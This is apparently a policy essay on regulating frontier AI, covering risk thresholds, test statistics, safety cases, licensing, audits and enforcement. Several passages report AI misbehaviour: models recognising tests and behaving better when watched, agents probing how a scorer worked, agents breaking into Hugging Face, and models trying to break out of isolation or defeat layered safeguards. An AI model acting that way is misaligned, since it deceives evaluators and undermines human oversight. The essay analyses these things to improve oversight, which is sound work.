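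A duty to use the best available safeguards may not be enough, because if every developer's protection against a capable agent were poor, they could all comply without improving it. A developer might also hesitate to show that a costly safeguard works if the law would then require every developer, including itself, to adopt it, although a company ahead of its rivals might welcome that. For the gravest dangers, a government could also bar developers from releasing a model with a named dangerous capability until some safeguard meets a minimum level of effectiveness. This might amount to a temporary ban, but only on the models for which a ban is easiest to defend.

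Legislators also have to decide how detailed the duty should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol. A company can more easily tell whether it can comply with a specific rule, but the method the rule requires may soon be outdated. A principle lets developers use better methods but leaves them less certain what they must do. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at designing them.

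That approach seems right for alignment, where a detailed rule would probably prescribe a method that nobody knows to be adequate. It is less necessary for incident reports or basic security for model weights, where developers already have practices that a legislature could copy into law. There, a vague principle would mostly let reluctant companies argue that they don't have to do what their competitors already do.

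## Can anyone show that a standard has been met?

Shen and colleagues note in their study of rules for government purchases of AI that a requirement nobody can check will not provide effective protection. Some requirements are easy to check, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. Showing that a model is safe enough is much harder, because somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable and then show that the model poses less than that.

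### What "safe enough" means in other industries

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity is not acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed thresholds from several industries, including these:

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
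| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
| Nuclear plants, UK | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant each year | 1 in 1,000,000 per plant each year |
| Aircraft, US | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | No separate figure |

The British and Swiss figures in the first two rows concern the same number of deaths but differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few worked theirs out from costs and benefits. The exact numbers are therefore partly arbitrary, but such limits can still be useful if everyone knows them in advance, as with speed limits.

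If a risk falls between the two British figures, a company may carry on only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This duty goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and many industries around the world have adopted it. A company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty is stricter than Learned Hand's formula. If a safeguard costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm, a company may leave it out under Hand's formula but probably has to install it under the British duty, since a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

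An inspector could apply this duty to AI one safeguard at a time. The inspector can see that a developer has left out a cheap and effective filter without knowing the model's total risk. But critics say that the duty is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. The duty also applies only below the upper threshold. Above that, the activity must stop regardless of the company's precautions, so someone still has to estimate the total risk.

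### How small the chance of a global catastrophe would have to be

A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to 0.001 expected deaths a year. An event that would kill eight billion people would need a yearly chance of only about 1 in 8 trillion to keep expected deaths at that level.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reached an even stricter figure. He was responding to physicists who had studied whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a particle that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent pointed out that with six billion people alive, this bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would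 require a risk no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) per year, even if future generations were ignored.

Kent also stressed that a bound on a risk is not an estimate of it. The physicists had shown that the chance was no higher than 1 in 50 million, and it could have been zero. Most of them were reassured mainly by theory, which gave strong reasons to think no such particle could form. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a frontier model will do, so they depend much more on the kind of bound Kent found inadequate.

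He recommended agreeing on acceptable bounds on risk before anyone proposes a risky experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in it. Otherwise the scientists who want to go ahead will tend to see the risk estimate first and then decide that it is small enough.

### Numerical thresholds for AI

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. METR found that most published frameworks describe dangerous abilities and compare them with test results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An outsider with access to the model could check whether it had reached that level, but deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough takes judgement.

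Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the acceptable risk directly. Capabilities are only a proxy for harm. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, it could spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. Fixing a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a risk threshold doesn't commit developers to today's safeguards, because they are free to find the cheapest way to stay below it.

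The main objection, as with probabilities of extinction, is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. One reason is that the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to divide a scenario into stages and give each to a different assessor, so that no assessor can easily manipulate the total. This doesn't protect against a bias the assessors share. If a biological attack has five stages and every assessor puts the chance of success at their stage at half its true value, the combined estimate will be 1/32 of the true value.

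The threshold's scope also matters. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If an AI law limited each danger but not the total, a developer could meet it by dividing its risks into more categories. A limit that counted only harm within 12 months of release could miss a biological weapon that takes years to build.

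For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them. Their main use would be to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If analysts think ten groups a year would attempt one, a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. Developers would then work out what level of laboratory skill in a model would add that much, and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. But if 100 groups would try, the allowed increase per group would be ten times too high, and the capability threshold would be too lenient. Because estimates can be wrong in this way, Koessler and colleagues would also have companies consult experts and apply general principles of safe design. A risk estimate above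 the threshold could trigger more testing, or a duty to notify the regulator, instead of an automatic ban.

This seems a sensible compromise while estimates are so poor. But a model can stay below every capability threshold and still pose more risk than the public would accept, because the link between capability and risk depends on guesses about attackers and defences that no test of the model can check.

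### What a clean test record can prove

Even for simple failures, testing establishes less than people might expect. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is a use drawn independently at random. The chance that the model passes n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 percent when p equals 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

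Ten thousand tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If people used the model a billion times a day, that bound would still allow 300,000 failures a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one. Testers can't run enough trials to bound the risk of a catastrophe directly. If people use a model 100 billion times a year, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster allows a chance of only 1 in 10^17 per use. Testers instead have to look for smaller failures that might lead to a disaster and estimate how often they would.

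The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. An aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure to support a bound of one failure in a billion flight-hours. Engineers instead combine evidence about separate parts. If each of three backup systems has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, all three will fail together in about one hour in a billion. About 3,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to support the 1-in-1,000 figure for each system.

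OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which several layers of protection guard against the failure of any one. But layers of protection around an AI agent may not fail independently, because a capable agent, unlike an aircraft's hydraulic system, might look for weaknesses in the backups. Suppose each of three layers stops all but 1 in 1,000 escape attempts, but 1 in 100 of the agents that get past the first layer can also defeat the other two. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the 1 in a billion that engineers would get by multiplying the three rates.

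### Why AI tests rarely meet the statistical conditions

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. AI testers often generate many prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely. Three million prompts from 300 templates might provide little more information than 300 independent trials, in which case the rule would bound the failure rate at 1 percent instead of one in a million.

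The trials must also resemble real use. For ordinary mistakes, developers can come close by sampling customers' requests. Sampling works less well for misuse because attackers choose their inputs. If only one prompt in a trillion gets past a safeguard, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. AISI's experts eventually found a way around every safeguard they tested. The hours they needed are a more informative measure of protection against misuse than a failure rate, though they apply only to attackers of similar skill.

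The way a model is used also changes after testing, as customers connect it to new tools, give it longer tasks and let it work with other agents. A developer that tested one agent at a time could have learned little about what 1,200 of them would do together.

Engineers can sometimes avoid sampling by proving mathematically that a formal model of a system has a desired property. Shen and colleagues note that engineers use such proofs widely in safety-critical systems, but that certifying neural networks, the technology behind frontier models, is still an active research area. Even a good method would need an exact statement of the property, and nobody has one for "gives no serious help to a terrorist".

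### What evaluations can miss

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that takes over a simulated network once has the ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes with approval a warning that no small team can draw out a model's full abilities as internet users will after release. Developers can allow for this by training a copy of the model to do its best at the dangerous task, and by setting the capability threshold well below the level they fear. A negative result is most convincing when the model also fails at much easier versions of the task, so confidence in negative results falls as models approach the threshold.

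A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of this rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of cases during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models behaved better when they thought somebody was testing them.

How much this matters depends on which tests a model recognises. It may be most likely to recognise tests for the gravest misconduct, because those scenarios are often the least natural. If recognition were random instead, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, a rate of 20.6 percent would hide only about a fifth of the misbehaviour, and testers could correct for it. A model may also recognise a test without giving any sign. Reading its written reasoning helps, but that reasoning isn't always a complete or honest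 account of what determines its behaviour.

Under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers would track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which the results block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is better than ignoring the problem, but a low rate could mean that the tests are realistic or that the model has stopped saying when it recognises one. Agents may also attack the evaluation itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they tried to learn how the scorer worked.

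Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR measures task length much as AISI does, but its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes 50 percent of the time, while AISI uses 80 percent. METR has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A law that required stronger safeguards above 40 hours would apply to this model under the two higher readings but not the lowest. METR could add longer tasks, but it would need to find out how long experts take to do them. If a task takes several weeks, developers might release better models before METR has calibrated it.

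### How a safety case is built

A safety case combines imperfect evidence in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so every case depends on some view of which risks are acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a case covers only a stated setting, so a good argument for letting employees use a model under supervision may be a poor one for releasing it to the public.

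Developers start with the main claim, divide it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and keep dividing those until evidence can support each one directly. The easiest argument to make is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. For cyberattacks, the 2026 test results make that argument hard to make about the most capable models, so developers have to argue that a model would not do harm or that they would prevent the harm.

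Suppose a developer claims that a model will not engage in "subversion" during internal use, meaning that it will not covertly work against the developer's intentions. The case for this could be based on four claims that Apollo Research has agreed to assess at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | How it could be wrong |
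|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Reviews of training data and of how graders scored the model | Reviewers missed tasks where deception earned a high score |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Results of attempts to make the model misbehave | The model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors missed it, or no good opportunity arose |
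| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which monitors look for planted examples | The planted examples were easier to spot than real ones |

Together, these claims are that the model had no reason to learn subversion, has shown none in tests or at work, and could not have planned any unnoticed. The argument is weakest at the fourth claim, that planning would be noticed. If that claim is false, a successfully deceptive model would also produce clean tests and records, so the second and third claims would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer should therefore examine the monitors especially closely.

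### Doubts about confidence in safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the engineers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had failed to identify the dangers that probably caused the fire. They were assessing a familiar machine, so people writing a safety case for a new kind of agent could easily do worse.

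Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have borrowed terms like "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering while dropping much of what made those practices rigorous. In older industries, engineers argue that a system meets a threshold society has already accepted. AI developers have no such threshold, so a well-organised safety case can show only that the developer is satisfied. This is a serious criticism of presenting a safety case as proof of safety, but even an incomplete case can help a critic find a bad assumption, as the example above shows.

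Pressure to release can also leave too little time for criticism. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thinks OpenAI rushes from launch to launch without leaving enough room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

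### OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases during training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would qualify as a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each more capable model may behave in new ways.

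Some of the guidelines address the bias of a case's authors. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team would write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the case, and the training team would have to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. The company would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovered a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Training would also stop automatically if staff did not respond to a priority alert in time.

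These are good provisions, but everyone with a veto would work for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use or release of a model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff, and would count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards blocked it. He doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, since a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of.

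By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases but "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it is still testing a model, so it relies heavily on isolation during testing. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps. With isolation, OpenAI can claim that a model couldn't act on a dangerous tendency, instead of claiming that it has none. That is easier to check, because an engineer can inspect a network for open connections. But a failed breakout shows only that these models did not find a way through, and a safety case based on isolation no longer applies once a company releases the model to people who want it to use the internet.

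### What an inspector could verify now

An inspector could verify that a developer ran the tests it promised, that someone wrote a dissent and that the right people approved the release. OpenAI's guidelines would make this easier by keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. Such checks reveal skipped steps, but a developer could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

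She could also repeat a demonstration to verify that a capability is present. She could verify that a safeguard withstood a particular group of experts for a particular number of hours, provided the report describes their skill and what they tried.

Nobody can currently verify that a highly capable model lacks a dangerous ability close to its tested limits, or that it has no tendency to deceive or disobey. Tests can still greatly lower the estimated probability of these dangers. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would detect the ability 80 percent of the time if present. A negative result lowers her estimate to about 5 percent. A second test with the same accuracy would lower it to about 1 percent, but only if it did not tend to miss the ability for the same reasons as the first. This reduction is useful, but 1 percent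 is still far higher than one in a million.

An agreed standard of evidence would at least let an inspector compare different developers' results. OpenAI has said that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Its latest proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time AI reaches an agreed threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the company has not specified the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check, which covers how well people can monitor a model.

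Legislators can write duties that inspectors can check, such as keeping records, running specified tests and adding safeguards when a dangerous capability appears. Tests are more likely to miss a real danger than to indicate a false one, so the law should also require developers to repeat them as methods improve. No one can currently show that a model is free of dangerous tendencies, so certifying that it is would be unjustified.

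## Can public bodies enforce the standards while rivals stay unbound?

Even a duty that inspectors can check has little effect unless a public body gets them access to the company and acts on what they find. The duty also binds only developers within the law's reach, so a rule that works perfectly on American companies may prevent little harm if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model a few months later.

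### How a rule can miss its aim

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four common proposals: public disclosure, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. It describes two ways such rules go wrong.

Guha and colleagues use the term "vertical misalignment" for cases where companies obey a rule but the harm continues. For example, a government might restrict large open models to prevent biological attacks, although attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots had given in a widely reported classroom exercise at MIT. They suggest that investigating the laboratories that make DNA to order might achieve more.

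Horizontal misalignment is a conflict between goals. For example, restricting open models might reduce the risk of catastrophe but would make it harder for outsiders to find bias and security flaws. Guha and colleagues object to laws that promise all of these goals at once and leave companies or officials to choose between them, though they don't say that governments should always prefer one goal.

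They also asked whether anyone could carry out each kind of rule, leaving aside whether Congress would pass it.

| Kind of rule | Main attraction | Main obstacle | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Cheap to start, and needs little agreement on what is safe | Somebody must check the information and be able to act on it | At best half of the federal agencies with known uses of AI published the inventory they owed |
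| Registration | Tells the government what exists | Officials may not check entries or punish omissions | Almost 55 percent of a sample of clinical trials broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided penalties |
| Licensing | Can stop a dangerous product before it does harm | Standards are hard to write for a model with no fixed use, and updates may need new approval | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, but these have narrow purposes |
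| Auditing | Needs fewer government staff | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit | The US audit regulator expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the company audits it inspected in 2022 |

A central argument against licensing is that frontier models have no fixed use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that the generality of generative AI makes it a poor target for regulation. But this objection is weaker against a licence that covers only a few named dangers. A crash test has to resemble the way people drive, but a test of whether a model can take over a computer network doesn't depend on whether banks or schools use it.

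### What has happened since

Guha and colleagues were right that the auditing industry was immature. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concluded in August 2026 that there was no healthy market for independent verification. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI also shares their doubts about compute thresholds and proposes that a regulator revise its thresholds regularly.

They feared that registration would overwhelm officials, because Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models and even a small fraction of these could swamp a registry. That has not happened with frontier models. According to ARI, only the largest training runs reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a registry limited to them would stay small while such training remains expensive.

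Guha and colleagues also compared the alarm about AI with a panic over home-made viruses in 2010, which faded when the predicted disasters did not happen. The comparison is still reasonable for biological weapons, where the added risk from models remains uncertain. It looks much less convincing for cyberattacks now that AI agents have broken into real organisations.

Their first recommendation, a system for reporting incidents, has become law in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Such a system needs little technical capacity to start and can reveal dangers that nobody listed in advance, but only if developers notice them.

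Guha and colleagues advised against creating a single agency for all AI, because at least eight federal agencies already regulate it in areas such as medicine, housing and finance. This objection applies much less to a small office for frontier developers, which could test whether AI models help with weapons without taking over the FDA's work on medical devices.

### The dispute over licensing

Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability. In June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor the data centres where companies train models, and that it would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper.

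They noted that training an image classifier to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million about eight and a half years later. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Training it took 384 chips 60 days. That would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they cite, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end. They concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

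Their other argument was that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models. A flaw in one model could then expose thousands of products built on it, and those companies would have more power over what people can say and over AI policy. Guha and colleagues also worry about concentration. They cite the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.141 billion in one study. Most of that, however, pays for research and trials rather than the licence.

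These two arguments conflict, because a licence that anyone could ignore would not give the licensed companies much of a monopoly. Both could still be partly true if law-abiding small companies gave up while criminals and foreign developers carried on. That would be the worst result, and it is most likely if a licence covers many models and costs a lot to obtain.

A licence limited to the frontier is easier to enforce than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. The companies that can train such a model have investors, well-known staff and enormous data centres, so they could hardly hide from a regulator or ignore one. The argument about falling costs applies mainly to developers who reach the same capability later. Licensing can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it for good, so its value depends on what people gain from the delay.

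Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* takes a middle position, arguing that licensing alone is not enough to oversee large language models, especially if only models above some scale need a licence.

### What the responsible bodies can do

Any of these schemes needs people who understand frontier models, and governments have few. According to Guha and colleagues, less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, warns that a shortage of skilled people and tools could make regulation counterproductive.

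Funding has also been limited. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. Both figures are starting sums, not current budgets. ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, which is at least ten times what Congress allotted in 2024.

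The bodies also differ in what they may legally do.

| Body | Access to models and information | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Voluntary | None of its own |
| AISI, United Kingdom | Voluntary | None |
| AI Office, European Union | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
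| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, California | Receives the reports that SB 53 requires | Can seek penalties but cannot block a release |

AISI has no power to compel developers, yet it has produced some of the best evidence on cyber risk, so voluntary access can work well. But a company can withdraw access, and may be most tempted to when it expects a bad result. The EU, by contrast, has strong powers but still needs the technical staff to use them well.

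The US government's formal powers are a poor guide to what it does. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly said it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. Yet ARI wrote two months later that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Companies evidently comply with requests they might be able to refuse. A statute would therefore mainly make existing federal influence over releases predictable, by stating the criteria and letting a court review the decision.

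### Whether penalties deter

A penalty deters a company only if it expects officials to find the violation and act on it. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined the maximum. Its expected penalty would be $100,000 in California, where the maximum is $1 million, and $150 million in the EU, where the maximum is 3 percent of turnover. The Californian penalty would hardly affect a decision about a major release, although bad publicity or a later lawsuit might.

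The clinical-trial example shows why the chance of enforcement matters. Sponsors who report late can owe thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided punishing them, and more than half of the sampled trials broke the rules. A regulator of a few large companies could watch each one more closely, but it might also be more reluctant to punish a company whose cooperation it needs.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Before imposing a fine, it has to gather documents, perhaps test the model, and hear the provider's reply, so four months is too short to judge whether it will use the power effectively. A better early sign would be whether the Commission asks for information that developers would rather not provide.

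### When the agency is late

A law that requires a government test before release has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. One option is to let the requirement lapse, so the developer may release the model untested.

Suppose the agency has 30 days to test a model, two teams to do the work, and each test takes three weeks. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams will finish two tests in time and the other two models will be released untested. Two more teams would solve this but might have little to do for the rest of the year. Developers could also exploit the deadline by submitting at a busy time or answering questions slowly. The most capable models most need testing, but they may take the longest to test, which would make them the most likely to be released untested.

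The other option is to block the release until the agency finishes. This removes the developer's reason to stall but gives the agency little reason to hurry. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers suspected that the agency saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. A ten-month wait would be close to a ban for a frontier model that competitors overtake within months.

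A compromise is to make the default depend on whether the developer can undo the release. If the deadline passed before the agency finished its test, the developer could offer the model on its own servers, with monitoring, but could not publish the weights until the test was done. The law could also pause the deadline whenever the agency was waiting for information the developer had to provide.

ARI's blueprint instead has emergency orders lapse. An order to halt a model would take effect at once and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This is easier to defend, because officials would have to file a petition within three days rather than finish a complicated evaluation. Once they filed, the order would stay in force while the court considered the petition. But it would expire if the court didn't rule within a fixed period, even if the model was dangerous.

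The time needed to create an agency is also a problem. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up a licensing body and its standards would take months, if not years, which supports Winter and Bullock's advice to build capacity early.

### Who should do the checking

ARI would at first have only government examiners test models and inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams to supervise the largest banks. Examiners would check both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. ARI separates these questions because an audit can easily confuse them. A developer that promises very little could keep its promises and still fall short of federal standards.

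Private verifiers could later help with the first question, but only in areas where the government certified that enough competent verifiers existed. At first, each developer would face both a government examination and one by a verifier of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would always decide whether frameworks were adequate, and would still do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills.

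ARI expects the government to struggle more with the volume of work than with its difficulty. ARI's blueprint covers five kinds of risk, so eight developers with two examinations for each risk would mean 80 examinations per cycle. This is far fewer than the 800 or more audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, reviewed in 2022. But far more people know how to check a company's accounts than how to test an AI agent for deception.

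Other designs give private bodies a larger role. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

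| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who decides what is adequate | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | The government at first, later both it and the developer | The government | None |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from licensed bodies | The government sets outcomes, private regulators set detailed rules | Not part of the basic design |
| SB 813 as introduced | The developer, from approved bodies | Mostly the private body | Some |
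| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | Mostly the developer, through its framework | None from the audit itself |

Competition between private regulators could make oversight cheaper and more inventive, but developers might choose the most lenient one. The government can prevent this only if it can tell when a regulator is too lenient, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply. ARI's plan is slower and costs the public more at the start, but it does not depend on the market developing.

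The Illinois audit requirement is the least ambitious of these designs and the only one that is law. The audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is the first of ARI's two questions.

### Independence and capture

Auditors tend to be more accurate when the company they audit does not choose or pay them. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds. In the best-known trial, in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers also assigned auditors at random and had some of their work rechecked, so the source of the auditors' pay may not explain the whole improvement.

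Early AI audits show what can go wrong. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have limited the audit's scope and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the result. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, framed the questions for its own audit and then lobbied for a New York City law that required such audits.

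Independent auditors are not necessarily competent. Guha and colleagues describe restaurant health inspectors who saw identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to record a major violation. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. AI auditors would need similar preparation, and the technology they audit changes faster than restaurant hygiene.

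ARI would have developers pay into a fund, run by the regulator, that would pay the verifiers. ARI would also rotate verifiers, restrict moves between examiners and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one company. The cap could be hard to apply because the market is small. If it were 20 percent, a verifier with no other business would need at least five clients, and there may be only about eight developers.

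People who write policy also move into the industry. Dean Ball, who proposed giving certified developers relief from liability, advised on the Carnegie report about California's law and has since joined OpenAI, according to the author notes by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. This doesn't show that he wrote his proposal to please a future employer. Some movement is unavoidable in a field with so few experts, and a long ban on it would discourage good people from taking government jobs. But such moves make published reasons and outside review more important.

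Politicians can misuse a regulator too. An official who can block a model on vague grounds could punish a company that criticised the government or favour its competitor. ARI's blueprint guards against this by naming the officials who may issue an emergency order, requiring substantial evidence of severe harm before a court upholds it, and ending the scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it.

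### How soon unbound developers catch up

Even if a government solves all these problems for developers in its own country, its standard will lose much of its effect on misuse once an unbound developer releases a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI compared them on cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months.

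Suppose a new capability would let criminals do $12 billion of damage a year once it was freely available. A standard that stopped all misuse of the bound developers' models would prevent only the damage done before unbound developers caught up, which would be $4 billion if that took four months and $7 billion if it took seven. A standard that cost $1 billion would still be worthwhile, but one that cost $10 billion would not, unless people used the delay to reduce the later damage.

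They could do so by giving defenders early access to the model. If four months of early access let defenders fix the weaknesses behind a quarter of the expected damage, that would save another $3 billion in each year that the threat continued, which could soon be worth more than the delay itself. Similar gains would be harder to achieve against biological weapons, because a government that has not already begun is unlikely to develop a vaccine or set up thorough screening of DNA orders in four months.

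The lag matters less for accidents. If a standard had prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, it would have prevented that harm whatever foreign companies did. An unbound developer might have a similar accident later, but there would still be one fewer accident. Duties to contain agents during training therefore keep more of their value than safeguards against misuse.

Securing model weights can lengthen the lead of developers bound by the standards, because a competitor that can't steal a model has to build its own. Other duties could shorten it. If testing took these developers away from research for a month, a four-month lead might become three. A short delay to the release alone would shorten the lead less, since the company could keep working on its next model, though it would lose some revenue.

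### Relocation and access to markets

Developers might also move to avoid a strict standard, though there is little direct evidence about this for AI. The closest comparison may be with pollution rules. The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed that research in 2017 and found that strict rules shifted some trade, jobs and factories, especially in energy-intensive industries, but that the effects were small compared with other influences. The comparison is imperfect because software is easier to move than a steelworks, although the data centres and specialists needed for frontier training are not.

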